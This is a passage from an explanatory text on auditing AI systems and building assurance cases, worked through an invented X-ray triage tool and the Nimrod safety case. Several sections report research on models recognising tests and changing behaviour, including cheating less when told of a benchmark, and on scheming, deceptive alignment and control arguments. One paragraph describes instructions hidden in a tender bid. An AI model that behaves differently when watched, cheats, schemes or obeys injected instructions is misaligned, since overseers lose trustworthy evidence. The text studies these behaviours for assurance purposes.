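| Training | Interim results for different groups of people | Confirm that developers dealt with the problems before release |
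| Pre-release testing | Full reports from red teams, who attack the model to find weaknesses | Judge whether the fixes address the cause or only the prompts that the red team used |
| Pre-release testing | Tests for dangerous capabilities | Check that testers tried hard enough to bring out what the model can do |

Auditors can use records of discarded data to find gaps in a training set. Suppose the X-ray vendor's staff threw out blurred images to clean up the data. If portable machines produced many of those images, the model would have had little training on images from portable machines.

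To confirm that the tested model is the released one, the auditor can compare cryptographic hashes. A hash is a short string that a computer calculates from a file, and changing even one number in the model produces a different string. The check takes little effort, and it is useful because a team under pressure may retrain a model after the tests and release the new version. The comparison also has to include the settings and the software that prepares each image, because the same X-ray model with a different threshold for raising a flag will miss a different number of images.

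Kim and colleagues also collect the source code, including the code developers used to analyse their results. An auditor who reruns that code might find that it silently skips any image the tool could not open. Those images would have stayed in the ordinary queue like any other miss, but the reported miss rate would exclude them.

Another check compares the specification with what the team built and measured. Benbouzid and colleagues call this compliance testing, and it can find faults such as a quality measure that does not fit the purpose. They count more than 20 ways to measure the quality of a machine learning model, many of which contradict one another, so a developer can easily choose a flattering one. A system can also meet its specification and still be unsuitable because the specification uses a bad measure. Benbouzid and colleagues therefore let auditors design their own tests,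 although this makes audits harder to compare. The trade-off seems worthwhile when the developer wrote both the specification and the tests.

### Tracing a hazard to a test result

Good test results may still leave a hazard untested. Traceability means that a reader can follow recorded links from each hazard to the requirement that addresses it, the control that meets the requirement, and the test of that control. Here is one chain for the X-ray tool, with an invented test. The test uses a more sensitive setting, which the vendor adopted after the risk analysis had assumed that the tool would miss 10% of urgent images.

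| Link | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The tool leaves an urgent image unflagged |
| Possible cause | Images from portable machines differ from the training data |
| Requirement | The miss rate stays below a stated limit on every type of machine |
| Control | More sensitive setting |
| Test | 1,000 urgent images with known diagnoses, sorted by type of machine |
| Result | 30 missed, 12 of them from portable machines |
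| Version | Hashes of the model and settings tested |

The auditor reads down the chain to check for hazards that no test covers, and up from the results to check for tests that address no listed hazard or results from a version the vendor has since replaced. The chain also shows which tests to repeat after a change. In this example, it exposes a gap. The 1,000 images are all urgent, so the test doesn't measure false alarms, which a more sensitive setting is likely to increase. That hazard needs its own chain and a test on routine images.

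Adler and Klaes describe a digital format for such links, the Digital Dependability Identity. Its core is a formal assurance case whose argument is linked to the hazard analysis, the system's architecture and models of how errors spread, such as fault trees. A reader can then see how engineers arrived at an assumption. Somebody still has to judge whether the reasoning is good, including whether the 1,000 images were a fair test of the requirement.

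### The rule of three

A test on a limited number of images estimates the miss rate, but the true rate may be higher. Auditors can calculate how much higher it could plausibly be. This calculation is simplest when the test has no failures.

Suppose that a tool misses each urgent image with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of no misses in n images is (1 − p)ⁿ. The higher the miss rate, the less likely a clean run becomes, so the auditor looks for the rate at which its chance falls to 5%:

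(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p. So n × p is about 3, and p is about 3/n.

Under the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n after n independent trials without a failure. A test of 1,000 images with no failures gives a bound of 0.3%. The earlier figure of 30,000 images for a miss rate below one in 10,000 comes from the same rule.

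The exact bound, which the rule of three approximates, is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) applies it to software that detects AI-written text. To show that fewer than 0.1% of human-written documents trigger a false alert, an auditor would need to test 2,995 of them in a row without a false alert, compared with 3,000 under the rule of three.

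The 95% means that if auditors ran many such tests, the bounds they calculated would be at or above the true rate at least 95% of the time. It is not the probability that the true rate lies below the bound from one particular test. Failures can also occur in use after a clean test. A clean run of 1,000 images does not rule out a miss rate of 0.3%, and at that rate the hospital group would still miss about three urgent images a year.

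Drug researchers use the same rule when a trial finds no case of some side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of such a trial to ask how many patients took part, for how long, and how thoroughly anyone looked for the effect. Thoroughness matters just as much in testing AI. If one radiologist decided which test images were urgent and overlooked a collapsed lung, the test would not count a miss when the AI system overlooked it too.

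### The bound when some tests fail

When some trials fail, auditors can use the Clopper–Pearson bound, which extends the same reasoning. Instead of the chance of no failures, they calculate the chance of k failures or fewer in n trials, and find the failure rate p at which that chance is 5%:

Σ C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, summed from i = 0 to k

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n trials fail. When k = 0, only the first term remains, which gives the formula above. For small failure rates, the bound is about 4.7/n after one failure, 6.3/n after two and 7.8/n after three.

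Statistical software solves the equation directly, usually through the beta distribution, as *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* (2026) does. That paper also compares the exact bound with others in 200 simulated tests of 200 trials each, with a true error rate of 10%. The exact bound averaged 14.3%, while Hoeffding's bound, which is more general, averaged 18.7%. Both are valid, but an auditor who uses the looser one may reject a system that the evidence supports.

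The invented results for the X-ray tool look like this:

| Images | Number | Missed | Miss rate | One-sided 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All urgent images | 1,000 | 30 | 3% | About 4% |
| From portable machines | 100 | 12 | 12% | About 19% |
| From other machines | 900 | 18 | 2% | About 3% |

The overall bound of 4% does not describe the risk for a patient whose X-ray came from a portable machine. The tool missed those images six times as often as the rest, and because there were only 100 of them, the true rate could plausibly be close to one in five. Chance is a poor explanation for the difference, because if the tool missed 3% of images from every machine, 12 or more misses among 100 would happen less than once in 10,000 such tests. The risk analysis had also named portable machines as a possible cause before anyone ran the test, which makes this result more credible than a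 bad result found by comparing dozens of groups, where some will look bad by luck.

All these bounds assume that the trials are independent. *CORE-RL* (2026), which uses the Clopper–Pearson interval to certify trained control software, meets this condition by drawing a new random starting state and new random disturbances for every trial. Sets of images or prompts often don't meet it. A thousand X-rays from 300 patients contain less information than a thousand from different patients, and a thousand prompts that reword the same 50 attacks are closer to 50 trials. The bounds also assume that the number of trials was fixed beforehand. If the vendor keeps adding images until the result looks good, the ordinary bound no longer holds, and the auditor needs a statistical method designed for repeated looks at the data.

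### Problems that a larger sample cannot repair

A bound applies only to cases like those in the test. Kapusta and colleagues warn that testers often cannot collect enough data to cover all foreseeable uses and uncommon situations. In the invented test, one image in ten came from a portable machine. But hospitals often use these machines for patients who are too ill to move, so the share could be much larger among urgent images. If half of the urgent images came from portable machines, the expected miss rate would be 0.5 × 12% + 0.5 × 2% = 7%, well above the 4% bound. Testing 10,000 images in the original mix, with the same miss rates, would lower the bound to about 3.3% and increase confidence in a figure that is too low for those urgent images.

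Leaked test items cause a different error. If the test images were in the training data, the model may have memorised the answers, and it will do worse on new patients than on the test. This can happen by accident when two X-rays of the same patient, taken a day apart, are split between the training and test sets, so the vendor should divide the data by patient, not by image. The vendor could also have tried several sensitivity settings on the 1,000 test images and kept the best, in which case the 3% is probably too low. The safest remedy is for the hospital group to collect its own set of recent images and never show them to the vendor. For a language model, whose training data may include much of the public internet, auditors need unpublished questions.

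Language models can often recognise a test and may behave differently when they do. The X-ray tool presumably does not have this problem, because it is a simple image classifier. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models a mixture of 413 records from tests and 333 from real use and asked which were which. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, where guessing gives 0.5. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and in every closed-source family the newest model did best. Li and colleagues measured only whether models can tell the difference when asked, not whether they think about it unprompted or act on it.

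Evidence about behaviour is mixed. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models at OpenAI in safety tests and in comparable real use. The tests gave AI agents long tasks that included warnings, restrictions or obstacles. All six models did worse in the tests than in real use, so the tests made them look less safe than they were. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for substantially raised or lowered success rates, depending on whether the stated purpose was correct.

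A small experiment with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 found the opposite bias. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) put the model in an environment that tempted it to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when a line at the start of the prompt said that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference to the earlier Fable 5.1 (57% against 53%). The experiment took a few days and used one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. The two results may be compatible, because the added line nearly told the model what the test was for, and that kind of information mattered at OpenAI.

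According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), Anthropic examined the internal workings of its models during automated audits and found that awareness of being tested had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how much or in which direction this changed the models' behaviour, which an auditor needs to know. Models may recognise tests often without this biasing the results much. In one study reviewed in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), adding or removing open-weight reasoning models' remarks about being tested had at most small effects on their answers.

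Because these findings are so mixed, an auditor cannot just subtract a few percentage points from every test score. It is better to compare tests with records of real use where they exist, as OpenAI has begun to do, and to repeat a test with different stated purposes to see how much the result changes. Sometimes neither is possible. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator who declined to assess a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the test. Declining was probably the right decision, and more useful to readers than a score that nobody could interpret.

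People also behave differently when they are observed. Radiologists who know an auditor is timing them may read scans faster that week, so records from before the audit was announced are better evidence of whether they normally meet the four-hour limit.

### How auditors get access

The same paper describes an experiment by Hua and colleagues (2025), who had trained a model to act differently in tests. They adjusted its internal activations to make it behave in a test as it did with real users. An auditor who can only send prompts to a model could not do this. Many checks in this stage also require material that a developer has good reasons to guard, such as model weights and reports of successful attacks.

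Gomez and colleagues set out which conclusions each kind of information can support. Policies and organisation charts show what a company intends. An auditor can judge a control's design from procedures and system documents, but judging its operation requires interviews, incident records and, for technical controls, the logs and test results themselves. Without enough of this evidence, the auditor should offer only "limited assurance", a recognised lower level of confidence, and explain how the missing evidence affects the conclusion.

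Auditors can do useful work with only partial access. METR, an independent evaluator, reviewed how OpenAI had tested whether people could retrain its open model gpt-oss-120b to reach dangerous capabilities. METR worked from descriptions of the method and did not have the model's weights or run its own tests. It could therefore criticise the method but not confirm the results.

Gomez and colleagues propose tiers of access for more sensitive material. General auditors would get read-only access to policies and governance documents through the company's normal systems. Only technical evaluators would see model weights, detailed records of attacks or investigations of security incidents. They would work in a clean room, a closed computing environment with no outside network and no way to export data. It blocks the clipboard, external drives and screen capture, lets evaluators reach only approved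 models, and logs everything they do. For the most sensitive items, such as the encryption keys for the weights, evaluators would have to come to a secure room at the developer's headquarters.

Developers can also limit how long evaluators have access and how many queries they can send, which makes it hard to copy a model or its reasoning on a large scale. OpenAI gave Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, this kind of access to the hidden reasoning of its o3 and o4-mini models.

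These arrangements have drawbacks for the audit. The developer can see from its logs what the auditors are looking for, and auditors who cannot take evidence away cannot show it to anyone who doubts their report. The parties should therefore agree in advance who may read the logs and which findings the auditors may publish. A limit on queries also limits how low a failure rate the auditors can establish. With 300 queries and no failures, the lowest upper bound they can put on the rate is about 1%.

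The lowest of Kim and colleagues' four overall grades is "inadequate access to perform the evaluation", so a company cannot avoid a bad grade by withholding evidence. For the X-ray tool, the auditor would most want to see the 30 missed images, especially the 12 from portable machines, because they could show how ill the missed patients were. A clean room would let the auditor and a radiologist examine the images without copying anyone's medical records. If the vendor still refused, the auditor would know how often the tool fails but not how serious the failures are.

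## What an assurance case is and how it is built

By the end of the implementation stage, the hypothetical hospital group has hazard lists, test results and records of how quickly its radiologists read images. Next, it connects this evidence in an assurance case.

ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022), part 2 of the international standard 15026, defines an assurance case as an "auditable artefact that provides a convincing and sound argument" for a claim in a given context, based on tangible evidence. In logic, an argument is sound if its premises are true and its conclusion follows from them. Read literally, the definition therefore excludes every failed case, even one with a single false premise. Adler and Klaes quote an older wording that requires only a reasoned, auditable artefact in support of its top-level claim. The older wording is more practical, because an auditor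 needs a name for the document before knowing whether it is good. The standard specifies the structure of a case but sets no requirements for the quality of its contents, so following it does not guarantee a good case.

### The parts of a case

A claim is a statement that is either true or false, and the top-level claim is the one the assurance case is meant to establish. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a paper on AI systems that act in the physical world, recommends making this claim specific enough to check by naming the versions of the system and model, the tasks, the tools, the operating domain, who has authority over the system, and the criteria for acceptable risk.

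Some of this can go into the context, which holds definitions and references to other documents. Definitions can change the result. If the radiologists called an image urgent only when a lung had almost completely collapsed, the tool might miss very few "urgent" images but still overlook many small collapses that later got worse.

An assumption is a statement that the argument depends on but does not establish, for example that a radiologist is on duty at all hours. If the hospital group later cuts the night shift, the conclusion loses its support even though every test result is still correct.

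The argument links the top-level claim to the evidence through sub-claims, which are smaller claims that together support a larger one. A reader has to check whether the sub-claims are true and whether, if true, they are enough to support the conclusion. *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles* (2024) likewise states that confidence depends on the justification for the inference from premises to conclusion as well as on the premises themselves.

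Test results can never guarantee how an AI system will behave next year, but an assurance case can still contain a logically valid argument if its authors add a premise such as "the test images resemble the images the hospitals will take". The premise remains uncertain, but stating it lets readers challenge it.

Evidence is the information at the bottom of the argument. ISO/IEC/IEEE want each item of evidence to include the artefact, the scope in which it applies, its uncertainty and its assumptions. For the test of the X-ray tool, the artefact is the test report and the scope is the tested version. The uncertainty includes the upper bound on the miss rate, and one assumption is that the radiologists labelled the test images correctly.

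### Checklists, test reports, certificates and system cards

A completed checklist shows that a developer took certain steps. Whoever wrote the checklist presumably had reasons to think those steps make a system safe, but the reasons are not listed. Adler and Klaes see the same problem in safety standards. An auditor can check every document a standard requires, but the argument that these documents demonstrate safety remains implicit. That argument may also depend on an outdated assumption, such as that safety functions are fairly simple.

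A test report gives results under stated conditions. An assurance case also needs a claim and a sound argument that the results support it. According to *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026), claims and evidence without such an argument create only the appearance of assurance, because nobody has examined whether the test results apply to the system in use. A certificate gives the outcome of an assessment, but usually not enough of the reasoning for a reader to check it.

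System cards are harder to tell apart from assurance cases. A system card is a document in which a developer reports a model's test results, risks and safeguards. It may contain most of the evidence for a safety case and some of the reasoning. But a developer can publish 200 pages of results without claiming that the remaining risk is acceptable or explaining why the results would show that. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) requires a safety case to explain why the information is sufficient, and treats the system as unsafe until someone argues convincingly that it is safe.

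They apply the same standard to a developer's safety framework, its general policy for managing risks. Showing that the developer followed its framework is not enough. If the framework permits release below some capability threshold, the case also has to justify that threshold.

### Two notations

Authors can write a case as ordinary text, but many draw it as a diagram. *A PRISMA-Driven Bibliometric Analysis of the Scientific Literature on Assurance Case Patterns* (2024) lists four notations, and two of them are common in work on AI.

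The University of York developed Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) in the 1990s. In a GSN diagram, a rectangle contains a claim, known as a goal. A parallelogram contains a strategy, or approach to supporting the goal, and a circle contains a reference to evidence. Context, assumptions and justifications have their own symbols, so readers can easily see the limits of a claim. Feakins and colleagues cite evidence from 2014 that three quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in GSN.

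The Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE) notation uses only the three kinds of element in its name. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the argument as a rule that connects what people know or assume to the claim they are investigating. People writing a case are supposed to write out this rule at each step, which makes the reasoning easier to inspect. CAE has no separate symbols for conditions and assumptions, so they can be harder to spot.

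Neither notation ensures sound reasoning, since an author can follow its rules and still link a claim to an irrelevant test. Feakins and colleagues found a published CAE case that linked evidence to the claim that an AI system posed no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, with no argument in between. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) points out that such notations leave the logic of the claims and the scope of the evidence to the analyst.

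### The case for the X-ray tool

The list below sets out the case for the X-ray tool. The hospital group, the tool and all the evidence are invented.

- Top claim: The tool is acceptably safe for sorting adult chest X-rays in these hospitals.
  - Context: The claim covers the tested version only. The tool changes the reading order, and a radiologist reads every image. "Acceptably safe" means that the residual risk passes the acceptance criterion that the group set in advance.
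  - Assumption: A radiologist is on duty at all hours.
  - Argument: If the group knows the hazards, if misses are rare and do limited harm, and if staff notice failures in time to act, the remaining risk is acceptable.
  - Claim 1: The vendor and the hospital group have identified the hazards.
    - Argument: Separate teams using different methods tend to find different hazards, so their combined list is less likely to omit an important one.
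    - Evidence: Records of both hazard analyses; the auditor's own list; the vendor's answer to each hazard that only the auditor found.
  - Claim 2: Missed images are rare.
    - Claim 2.1: The tool missed few urgent images in a test.
      - Evidence: The report on 1,000 urgent images, of which the tool missed 30; hashes of the model and settings.
    - INFERENCE THAT NEEDS ITS OWN JUSTIFICATION: Because misses were rare in the test, they will be rare in daily use.
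      - Claim 2.2: The test images resemble the urgent images that these hospitals take.
        - Evidence: A comparison of patients' ages, how ill they were and which type of machine took the image.
  - Claim 3: The four-hour rule limits the harm of a miss.
    - Claim 3.1: Few patients with a missed image will come to serious harm within four hours.
      - Evidence: A clinical review of past cases in which a radiologist read an urgent image late.
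    - Claim 3.2: Radiologists keep to the limit, including at night and on holidays.
      - Evidence: A year of recorded reading times; the results of sending dummy images at night.
  - Claim 4: Staff will notice failures.
    - Claim 4.1: Radiologists will report misses.
      - Evidence: A trial in which they recorded every collapsed lung that they found in an unflagged image.
    - Claim 4.2: Staff will know when the tool has stopped working.
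      - Evidence: The report of a drill in which technicians switched it off.

The marked inference is the weakest step, because portable machines may produce a larger share of urgent images in daily use than they did in the test. If so, claim 2.2 is false. The group could recalculate the miss rate for its own mix of machines, or it could narrow the top claim to images from fixed machines and keep portable images out of the tool. It should not rely on claim 3 to make up for the weak inference.

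The main argument also has a gap. All four claims could be true even if many false alarms delayed other patients' images. The hazard list includes false alarms, but listing a hazard does not control it. The group needs a fifth claim, that false alarms delay other images only slightly, supported by evidence from a test on routine images. This gap would be harder to see in a folder of separate reports. The next section covers a more systematic search for defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt part of a case.

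The writers of an assurance case can start before they have the evidence. *Ethical Assurance* (2021) describes the GSN procedure, in which the writers start with a goal, choose a strategy for supporting it, state the basis for that strategy, and look for evidence last. They mark any part they can't yet write as an "undeveloped argument", the ISO/IEC/IEEE standard's term for a placeholder, and the case remains incomplete until a real argument replaces it. Before the drill, for example, claim 4.2 would have had nothing under it, and the group would have seen that it needed to arrange a drill.

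AI systems can now draft much of this structure. A good safety case used to be decent evidence that its authors understood the system, but Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that a coherent document may no longer show this. An auditor of the X-ray case could check its authors' understanding by asking them, without the document in front of them, how losing the night shift would affect the top claim.

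### The main forms of argument

One way to argue that a system is safe is to show that it cannot cause the harm. The X-ray tool's design is enough to show that it cannot delete an image, but a general-purpose model's design reveals much less about what it can do.

In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) use tests to support an "inability argument", which holds that a model is not capable of causing a catastrophe. A red team works out how users or the model itself could cause one if nothing restricted them. It then designs easier tasks that anyone carrying out those strategies would have to be able to do. If the model fails these tasks even after developers have trained it to do them, Clymer and colleagues infer that it could not carry out the real strategies either.

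This inference is limited by the red team's imagination, and it can become outdated when someone gives the model better supporting software. An illustrative case by Buhl and colleagues therefore includes a safety margin for a year of expected improvements in prompting and supporting software, and requires a new case once the margin is used up. If a model already has the dangerous ability, an inability argument fails whatever the margin.

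The developer can then argue that safeguards prevent the harm, which Clymer and colleagues call a control argument. A developer making this argument assumes that some users or copies of the model will pursue the best available strategy for causing a catastrophe, and testers try to get past the safeguards. The hospital group can make a milder assumption, since a simple image classifier does not try to harm anyone, but it still has to consider ordinary breakdowns, such as a server crash that disables both the tool and the alarm for overdue images.

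Clymer and colleagues describe two further forms of argument for more powerful systems. A trustworthiness argument is that a model reliably behaves well, even though it could cause a catastrophe. A deference argument relies on the judgement of AI advisers that have themselves been shown to be trustworthy. Both require evidence that good behaviour in tests will continue outside them, which is difficult to get from models that can detect when they are being tested.

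A comparative argument only has to show that the new system does no worse than something people already accept. The hospital group might argue that patients with urgent images wait no longer with the tool than in the present queue. This form is useful when the absolute risk is unknown, but the new system can meet the standard while sharing the comparator's faults. If the present queue is dangerously slow, an equally slow tool is no safer. In a review of 112 studies, Lee and colleagues found that comparative claims often omit how well anyone has checked the comparator, or how much worse the new system may be.

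### The AI tender evaluator

Lee and colleagues also built a comparative case for a government pilot. Two people normally score each bid for a public contract independently, on criteria such as compliance, value for money and risk, and then settle their differences. The pilot replaced one of the two reviewers with the language model GPT-4o. The model received the bid, the policy documents and the scoring rules, but no training on earlier decisions, because copying past scores would have inflated its agreement with people.

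Bids have no definitively correct scores, so the researchers measured consistency. They prepared 200 synthetic tenders and had pairs of humans, and pairs made up of a human and the AI, assess them under the same protocol. The inconsistency rate was 3.0% for the human pairs and 2.8% for the pairs with the AI. The 2.8% rate was also below a preset limit of 5%. Lee and colleagues conclude that an agency can safely adopt the AI-based process alongside the existing one or as a partial replacement for it.

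The evidence does not support the top claim, which covers safety, fairness and reliability, because the numerical argument rests on inconsistency alone. Two reviewers can be consistent with each other and still be wrong, for example if both undervalue small suppliers. The AI could also add a risk that the baseline doesn't have. A supplier might hide instructions to the model in its bid, and consistency on ordinary synthetic tenders would not show whether the model follows them.

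The 5% limit has a different problem because meeting it would not show that the AI is no worse than a human reviewer. To show that, the researchers needed to limit the difference between the AI-human rate and the rate for two humans, but they limited only the AI-human rate. A system with a rate of 4.9% would have passed, although that is more than 60% higher than the rate for two humans.

Even the result below 5% may be less secure than it looks. If each tender counts as either consistent or inconsistent, 2.8% of 200 is five or six tenders, and the one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound would be about 5.2% or 5.8%, which is over the limit. Lee and colleagues base their 95% confidence on resampling, and their rate may average several scores per tender, which could justify a tighter bound. A reader would need the individual scores to check.

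The pilot is still a useful example because the structure of the case makes these objections easy to state. A narrower claim would have been defensible, namely that replacing one human reviewer with GPT-4o did not noticeably change how often the reviewers disagreed on 200 synthetic tenders. An agency could reasonably use that finding to justify a closely watched trial on real bids.

### Modular cases

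Adler and Klaes want suppliers to state guarantees and assumptions, which can form part of a modular assurance case. In a modular case, each organisation writes the part it can support. A supplier argues that its component has certain safety properties, the manufacturer argues that the whole product is acceptably safe for its intended use, and the operator argues that the product is acceptably safe where it is actually used. Each organisation passes on the assumptions that it cannot guarantee itself.

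If the X-ray vendor had licensed its image model, the parts might look like this:

| Organisation | Claim | Assumptions passed on |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier of the image model | The model misses few collapsed lungs | Adult patients; images from the listed types of machine |
| Vendor of the tool | The tool sorts chest X-rays acceptably safely | The supplier's assumptions; a radiologist reads every image within four hours |
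| Hospital group | The tool is acceptably safe in these hospitals | None; the group has to meet the remaining assumptions or restrict the use |

The hospital group can rely on the supplier's tests without repeating them, but it has to check every assumption that reaches it, and a missing assumption can do a lot of damage. For example, if the vendor forgot to pass on the list of machines, the group might connect a portable machine that the supplier never tested, and all three cases would still look complete.

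Problems can also arise between modules, as when the four-hour rule conflicts with the tool's flags. To find them, Clymer and colleagues first assess what each subsystem could do alone, then look for harm from their interactions. Someone therefore has to be responsible for the argument about the whole system. The operator is usually in the best position to do this, since only the operator can see all the parts at work. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* is stricter about reuse and allows no transfer of evidence from one deployment to another. That would avoid some bad inferences, but it would also lose much of the saved effort that makes modular cases attractive.

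Assurance cases for products built on frontier models usually lack the supplier's module. Barrett and colleagues examined a fictional company, RobotCorp, which makes robots that work beside people and wants an AI agent to write its product code. They considered the danger that the agent might scheme, or secretly work against its users. They could start from a potential component case that Google DeepMind had published, but they report that frontier developers do not currently supply such cases to customers. A real company in this position would have to argue about a model it can't inspect, or assume the worst about the model and rely on its own safeguards.

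### The dispute over release-only cases

Feakins and colleagues object that a safety case written only to justify a frontier model's release amounts to an argument that testers found nothing wrong. They compare frontier models with aircraft, which are safe because engineers reduced the risks throughout development, not because no test flight crashed. Tests, such as those for bird strikes, are only one part of the argument that an aircraft is safe.

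They give examples of earlier decisions that belong in the case. A developer might change the training data to limit what a model knows about chemical or biological weapons. Before a more capable design is built, its managers might also consider whether it is worth having if people can no longer follow the model's reasoning. Their example case, drawn in GSN, covers these weapons and deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims. For each danger, it has separate arguments about controls during development, at deployment and afterwards. The example is basic and draws its evidence from published research, so it illustrates the structure of a case but does not show that any particular model is safe.

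If the vendor of the X-ray tool had begun its assurance case before training, with a claim that the training data covered every type of machine, a reviewer could have asked why any images from portable machines had been discarded while they were still easy to put back. At release, the vendor could only retrain the model or restrict its use.

The 2024 papers by Clymer and colleagues and by Buhl and colleagues predate this criticism but contain part of an answer to it. Clymer and colleagues focus on deployment, which for them includes a developer's internal use of a model, but they note that their framework could be adapted to decisions about whether to continue training. They also want auditors to keep checking a case after release and to revoke the certification if new evidence invalidates it. Buhl and colleagues go further, suggesting that a safety case could inform the decision to start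 a training run and that the development team could use it throughout the lifecycle to decide which safeguards to add.

Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that Buhl and colleagues discuss these steps, but only briefly. This assessment seems fair, because a developer who wanted to write a case before training would find little in either paper about what to include.

A better defence of late evidence is that developers discover many of a model's capabilities only after training, as Lee and colleagues emphasise, whereas engineers can predict much of an aircraft engine's behaviour from its design. So careful decisions during development cannot replace tests of the finished model. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) adds that traditional assurance cases assume a fairly stable system, stable evidence and changes that people manage, and that AI agents strain all three assumptions. Developers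 therefore cannot simply copy the practice of older industries.

Work on the case should still start before release. Later work has mostly extended the case into the period of use instead. Lee and colleagues describe "dynamic" safety cases, which link claims to live measurements so that the case changes with the system, but at most a tenth of the studies they reviewed connect claims to monitoring and governance after deployment. Their proposed tool would also include risk assessments at the design stage. Barrett and colleagues report that their analysis of RobotCorp changed the system and the decision as well as the safety argument. Feakins and colleagues want a case to have this kind of influence, but RobotCorp is fictional and was choosing how to use a model, not how to train one.

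ISO/IEC/IEEE agree with Feakins and colleagues that a case should start at the earliest stage of the lifecycle and continue through the last. For a frontier model, the developer could write the main claims before training, leave arguments undeveloped where they depend on test results, and state which results would make it stop or change the design. The tests would still come late, but the developer could no longer choose the claims to fit the results.

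## How an assurance case is challenged

A developer that fixes its claims in advance can still write a well-organised case for an unsafe system. The people who write a case usually believe in the system already, which makes them prone to confirmation bias, the tendency to notice and trust whatever fits one's beliefs. In the invented X-ray example, the vendor's staff might study the 30 urgent images that the tool missed and conclude that most were unusually difficult. They may be right, but someone who expected the tool to fail would also have asked whether the 970 successes were unusually easy.

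The vendor has reasons to want the assurance case to be accepted. By the time its staff write the last part, it has spent most of the money and probably promised the hospitals a release date, so few people will be pleased if an employee then finds a serious flaw. The case can be misleading even if nobody lies, so people with no stake in the release need to challenge it before anyone relies on it.

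### The Nimrod safety case

The standard example of a failed safety case comes from the Royal Air Force. On 2 September 2006 one of its Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan just after refuelling in the air. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, recounts in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (2013) that the crew could not reach the fire and that the area had no automatic fire suppression. The aircraft exploded six minutes after the first fire warning, killing all 14 people on board.

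In the executive summary of his report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Haddon-Cave calls the aircraft's safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a project team at the Ministry of Defence had drawn it up between 2001 and 2005, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", and the fire hazard from the hot pipe was in both groups. Its staff did not disclose the scale of this unfinished work when they handed over the case. The ministry's team signed the case off and later rated the fire hazard "Tolerable". QinetiQ also signed it off, although its representatives had not read any of the reports. In its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009), BAE Systems apologised and accepted full responsibility for failings in how it had applied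 its procedures.

Many of those involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. But much of that record came from when the aircraft were younger, were used less and did not have the permanent refuelling equipment that probably caused the leak. That equipment dated only from about 1989, and the air force had used the fleet much more heavily since the late 1990s.

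Haddon-Cave's 2017 speech *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* calls safety cases "invaluable" but lists a dozen common faults in military ones. Consultants who may never have seen the aircraft write at great length, partly to justify their invoices. They give trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones, and they argue that the aircraft is safe when they should be asking what could make it unsafe. At the Nimrod's home base, very few people knew that the safety case existed. Diagrams don't solve the problem of length, and Haddon-Cave has seen some in Goal Structuring Notation that were yards long.

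He also criticises auditors for examining how people produced a case rather than whether it is any good. Witnesses at the Ladbroke Grove rail crash inquiry had already made the same complaint. One former railway inspector said that auditors tended to follow paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

### Defeaters

A useful challenge has to give a specific reason to doubt part of the case, which is called a defeater. A defeater can apply to a claim, an inference or a piece of evidence. For example, "radiologists may miss the four-hour limit at night" is specific enough to investigate, unlike "hospitals are complicated".

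A rebutting defeater is a reason to think that a claim is false. For example, the bursting of a hot-air duct on another Nimrod in 2004 was a reason to doubt any claim that such ducts were safe. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt an inference. The Nimrod fleet had flown for 30 years, but the later changes weakened the inference that it was therefore still safe. An undermining defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence itself, as when an adviser signs off reports without reading them.

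What the authors have to do next depends on the kind of defeater. If a rebutting defeater is correct, they must change the claim or the system. If an inference fails, a narrower claim may still follow from the same evidence. If the evidence is bad, the claim may still be true, and better evidence might support it.

Here are three defeaters for the case for the X-ray tool. All the details are invented.

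| Defeater | Target | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor's test images came from other hospitals, whose patients and machines may differ | The inference from few misses in the test to few misses in daily use | A test of the same version on recent urgent images from the group's own hospitals |
| Radiologists miss the four-hour limit at night | The claim that they keep to the limit | Reading times for each hour of the day, and unannounced dummy images at night |
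| The figure of 5% serious harm among missed patients is a group of doctors' estimate | The evidence that a miss does limited harm | Medical records of patients whose urgent images waited too long in the past |

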